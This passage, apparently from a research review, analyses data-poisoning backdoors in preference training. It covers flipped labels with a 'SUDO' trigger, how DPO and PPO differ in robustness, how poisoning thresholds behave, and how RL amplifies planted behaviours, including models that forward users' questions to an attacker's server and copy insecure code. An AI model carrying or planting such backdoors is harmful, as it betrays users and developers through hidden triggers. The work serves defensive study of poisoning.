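Their method of selecting flips is also suited to DPO in particular. They describe the attack as maximizing the error of DPO training on clean labels, and leave finding an equivalent ranking for PPO to future work. The 0.5% figure therefore shows that an attacker with a suitable DPO model can steer DPO efficiently. It is unknown whether an attacker with a score designed for PPO could do the same to PPO.

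A reward model might instead protect the policy by averaging out false labels. It should then still rank triggered answers correctly when few labels are false, but Rando and Tramèr's reward models failed to do so when only 0.5% were. A reward model could still offer some protection if a few flips reverse the rankings but leave the score differences small, because harmful answers would then bring little extra reward during PPO.

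Rando and Tramèr's plots are consistent with the weaker version, since the reversal gets stronger as the poisoning rate rises. However, they normalized the score differences before plotting them, so the plots don't show the absolute size of the differences, which PPO weighs against the KL penalty. If PPO reached the optimum at β = 0.1, even a lead of 0.2 for the harmful answer would make it about seven times as likely as a safe answer that started out equally probable.

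Smoothing could matter more for flips without a trigger. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. With fewer comparisons, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, as their theory predicts when the preferences follow a simple rule.

Scattered false labels follow no simple rule, so a model biased toward simple rules should fit them only partly. A trigger follows a simple rule, such as "prefer the harmful answer if the prompt ends in SUDO", which a reward model should learn from few examples. Reward-model pipelines may therefore be more robust than DPO to careless annotators' errors, but not to triggers. No direct comparison of the two methods has tested the prediction about careless annotators.

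The KL penalty appears in both objectives, so it can cause a difference only if its strength, β, differs or if training applies it differently. Sanderson and colleagues found a large gap in experiments where β differed between the pipelines, while the 10% test used equal values and showed no gap. This is consistent with β causing much of the gap, but the 10% test was too insensitive to settle the question. Repeating the newer PPO runs at β = 0.1 would test this directly.

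The two pipelines also apply the penalty differently. PPO computes it on answers the policy has just written. DPO's loss contains only the two responses in each comparison, so it doesn't directly restrain the probability of any other text. Swamy and colleagues discuss a proof that DPO therefore needs broader data to stay close to the reference model. They doubt that this fully explains why reward-model pipelines usually produce better models, because adding an explicit penalty to DPO closes only part of the gap.

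Rando and Tramèr's PPO also included a loss term that DPO lacks, which kept training the policy on ordinary pretraining text to preserve its general abilities. This term might also have slowed the policy's learning of the backdoor, but they report no runs without it.

### Rewards that PPO never reaches

PPO reinforces only answers that the policy writes, so attacks should succeed with a smaller share of labels flipped when the policy already shows some of the behavior the attacker wants. An attacker who can plant that behavior before PPO should also need fewer flips.

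Both predictions fit the experiments fairly well. RankPoison only had to make answers longer, and it worked through PPO at a 3% poisoning rate without a trigger. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacks succeeded most reliably when the starting model already mentioned the target, and Sanderson and colleagues had to corrupt the supervised data as well as the reward model.

The attacker's prompts also give the policy chances to sample harmful answers during PPO, which the reward model can then reward. At a poisoning rate of 5%, one epoch of PPO on the harmlessness data includes about 2,130 triggered prompts, compared with 212 at 0.5%. If the starting model gave a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 100, and PPO sampled one answer per prompt, the epoch would produce about 21 harmful answers at 5% but only two at 0.5%, if the policy did not change during the epoch. DPO does not depend on this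 sampling, because its training data includes a harmful response for every triggered prompt.

The most useful number that Rando and Tramèr don't report is how often their models answered triggered prompts harmfully before PPO. Harmful answers may not have been rare, since the supervised data already paired SUDO with the more harmful responses. If they were common, a lack of harmful samples can't explain why the attack failed at 4%.

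The 5% threshold may look sharper than it is because of how Rando and Tramèr measured the backdoor. They generated test answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If PPO raised the chance of a harmful answer from 1% to 30%, greedy decoding would usually still produce a harmless one. A backdoor that grew steadily with the poisoning rate could then seem to appear all at once. Sampling several answers to each prompt would reveal the growth.

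A policy can also learn to give a harmful answer that it doesn't write at the start of training, if the reward model scores each small step toward that answer more highly. With length, adding a few words already earns a little more reward. Reward may rise less steadily as responses move from refusal to compliance. Many of the harmlessness comparisons contain two unhelpful responses, and a reward model trained on them may not consistently reward an answer that is only slightly more compliant than a refusal.

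DPO doesn't have to sample the harmful response during training, but a model trained with it can still learn a preference without generating text that reflects it, as happened in the poisoning tests on Pythia and Qwen. Under both methods, then, learning to rank answers doesn't guarantee that the model will write the preferred ones. The extra difficulty for PPO probably depends on the model and the settings, which would help explain why the gap between the methods was large on Qwen3 1.7B and absent on Llama 2.

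### On-policy training without PPO

Studies of why reward-model pipelines usually outperform DPO help separate the effect of sampling from that of PPO, although they don't involve flipped labels. In the summarization experiment by Swamy and colleagues, DPO did better when it trained on the policy's own summaries, ranked by a reward model (online training), than on the original comparisons (offline training). Both versions took the same number of gradient steps. Running the online version on a finished DPO model improved it further without new human labels.

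This is puzzling, because the reward model that ranks the new samples learned from the same comparisons, so the samples add no information about what people prefer. Neither stage of a reward-model pipeline receives evidence about which labels are false. The pipeline can therefore protect against flips only when some of the information in the labels is lost, either because the reward model doesn't fit some labels or because the policy never produces the responses that the false ones reward.

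Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the online advantage:

- **More samples.** They nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the summaries barely improved.
- **Broader data.** They replaced the original comparisons, which came from many models, with comparisons between summaries from a single model. Online training still improved a finished DPO model.
- **Better generalization.** Separate reward models were better than implicit rewards at picking the best of several new summaries, but they were also better on held-out comparisons like those in training. Generalization to unfamiliar text therefore can't be the whole cause.

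They favor the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary almost as well as one the same size as the policy. The reward-model pipeline first learns a simple rule for judging, so it only has to search among policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO has to search among all policies. Like Shi and colleagues' work, this explanation implies that the reward-model pipeline gives some protection against scattered flips but little against flips tied to a trigger.

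Swamy and colleagues' design would make a good test of flipped labels. A researcher could corrupt the comparisons once, then run the offline and online versions with the same β and optimizer. If only the offline model developed the backdoor, the protection would have to come from the reward model or the sampling, and PPO's update rule would not be needed to explain it. None of the experiments in the table separates these possible causes.

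The relative capacity of the two models also affects which pipeline does better. In another experiment on GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues froze half of the policy's layers, and the reward-model pipeline did better than online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last layers of the reward model, online DPO did better. A very limited reward model might protect a policy by being unable to represent the trigger, but it would also be worse at scoring responses.

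On-policy data could also help an attacker. If annotators rate the current model's own answers, a false label rewards an answer the policy has just generated. This removes much of the protection that exists when false rewards fall on answers the policy can't reach.

### When reinforcement learning strengthens a planted behavior

Reinforcement learning can make a rare behavior common if the reward consistently favors it. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, the attacker added supervised examples that taught Qwen3 8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to forward a user's question to the attacker's server. After supervised training, the models did this in at most 0.2% of their answers. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on clean data then raised the rate to 40–98% on prompts like those in training and 13–30% on other prompts.

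The reward favored the behavior because the server returned correct answers. Training rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and the models got many of the questions wrong on their own. In one run on Qwen, accuracy rose from 44% to 97% while the share of answers that used the server rose from 2% to 97%. GRPO rates each answer relative to the others in its group, so a single correct answer from the server gets a high rating when the others are wrong.

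The timing supports this account. On Qwen, answers that used the server began to receive higher rewards than other answers about 80 steps into training, well before the model used the server often. The paper reports a usage rate of exactly zero for the first 144 steps, which can't be true if those answers were already receiving rewards. At the listed setting of 64 answers per step, a rate of 0.2% would mean about one use every eight steps, which is easy to miss on a graph.

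The model still had to train on a large enough share of poisoned examples first. When a second Qwen model had trained on a lower share, the same 600 steps of reinforcement learning didn't strengthen the behavior. This fits the idea that PPO and similar algorithms can't reinforce behavior the policy doesn't sample.

The attacker in this experiment planted the behavior with written examples, not flipped labels, and the reward correctly measured what the developer had asked for. The result is a counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning on clean data removes earlier poisoning. Sanderson and colleagues found that PPO with a clean reward model suppressed a planted backdoor, but their reward model penalized harmful answers. Whether reinforcement learning strengthens or suppresses a planted behavior depends on which answers get higher rewards. Flipped labels can reverse that ranking,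 since a corrupted reward model may give harmful answers higher rewards whenever the trigger is present.

Reinforcement learning can also spread a behavior that earns no reward by itself. In one version of the attack, the server attached code with a security flaw to each correct answer, and Qwen learned to copy both. The share of insecure code in its answers to new programming questions rose from 6% to 72%, even when it didn't contact the server. A policy could therefore learn a trait even if the developer finds that the reward model has no preference for it.

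### Percentages and counts

Every threshold in the table is a percentage, which makes sense only if an attacker needs to flip more labels in a larger dataset. Rando and Tramèr favor this view, but they never varied the dataset size, so their experiments can't distinguish the effect of the percentage of labels flipped from the effect of the number flipped.

Souly and colleagues' pretraining result suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. According to Anthropic, those documents paired a trigger with random gibberish. Producing gibberish after a trigger is probably easier for a model to learn than complying with any harmful request.

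Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make an attack stronger. They instructed a copy of Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

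Their closest test to flipped labels used images of handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The resulting classifier misclassified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the extra data had to resemble the poisoned images to strengthen the effect.

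Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can attribute the new behavior to the task. Similar examples without the trigger show that the task isn't responsible. In their model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. Once there is enough clean data for contrast, L depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Doubling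 the clean data hardly changes L, but doubling the poisoned examples raises it to 0.86.

Preference datasets already contain this contrast, because most of their prompts resemble the triggered ones but lack the trigger. More clean comparisons might therefore do little for an attacker. The digit classifier gives another reason for caution. It almost always answered 7 on patched images of 0 to 4, the digits the attacker had mislabeled, with or without the extra clean images, which mattered only for other digits. The harmlessness experiments tested models on the kind of prompt the attacker had corrupted.

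Clarke and colleagues cite the 5% threshold for PPO as a case in which clean data weakens poison. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Rando and Tramèr reduced the number of corrupted comparisons whenever they increased the share of clean ones. In their own experiments, Clarke and colleagues found that too much clean data weakened the effect once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. This limit doesn't seem to apply to DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues used batches of 16 comparisons, so with 0.5% of comparisons flipped, only about one batch in 12 or 13 contained a flip, and the attack still worked.

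Some evidence suggests that the percentage of poisoned examples matters more than their number. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a study of fine-tuning, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. But the same result would occur if 2,000 poisoned examples were enough for the full effect. The 40% poisoning rate is also higher than any in the table.

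Even if the number of triggered comparisons determines what DPO or a reward model learns, their share can still matter for PPO. Suppose a dataset is ten times as large as the harmlessness set but contains the same 2,130 triggered comparisons, which now make up 0.5% of the data. If the developer runs PPO on only a tenth of the prompts to save computation, about 213 of those prompts will be triggered. The reward model could be as corrupted as it was when 5% of the harmlessness set was triggered, but the policy would have no more chances to write a harmful answer than it had when 0.5% of that set was.
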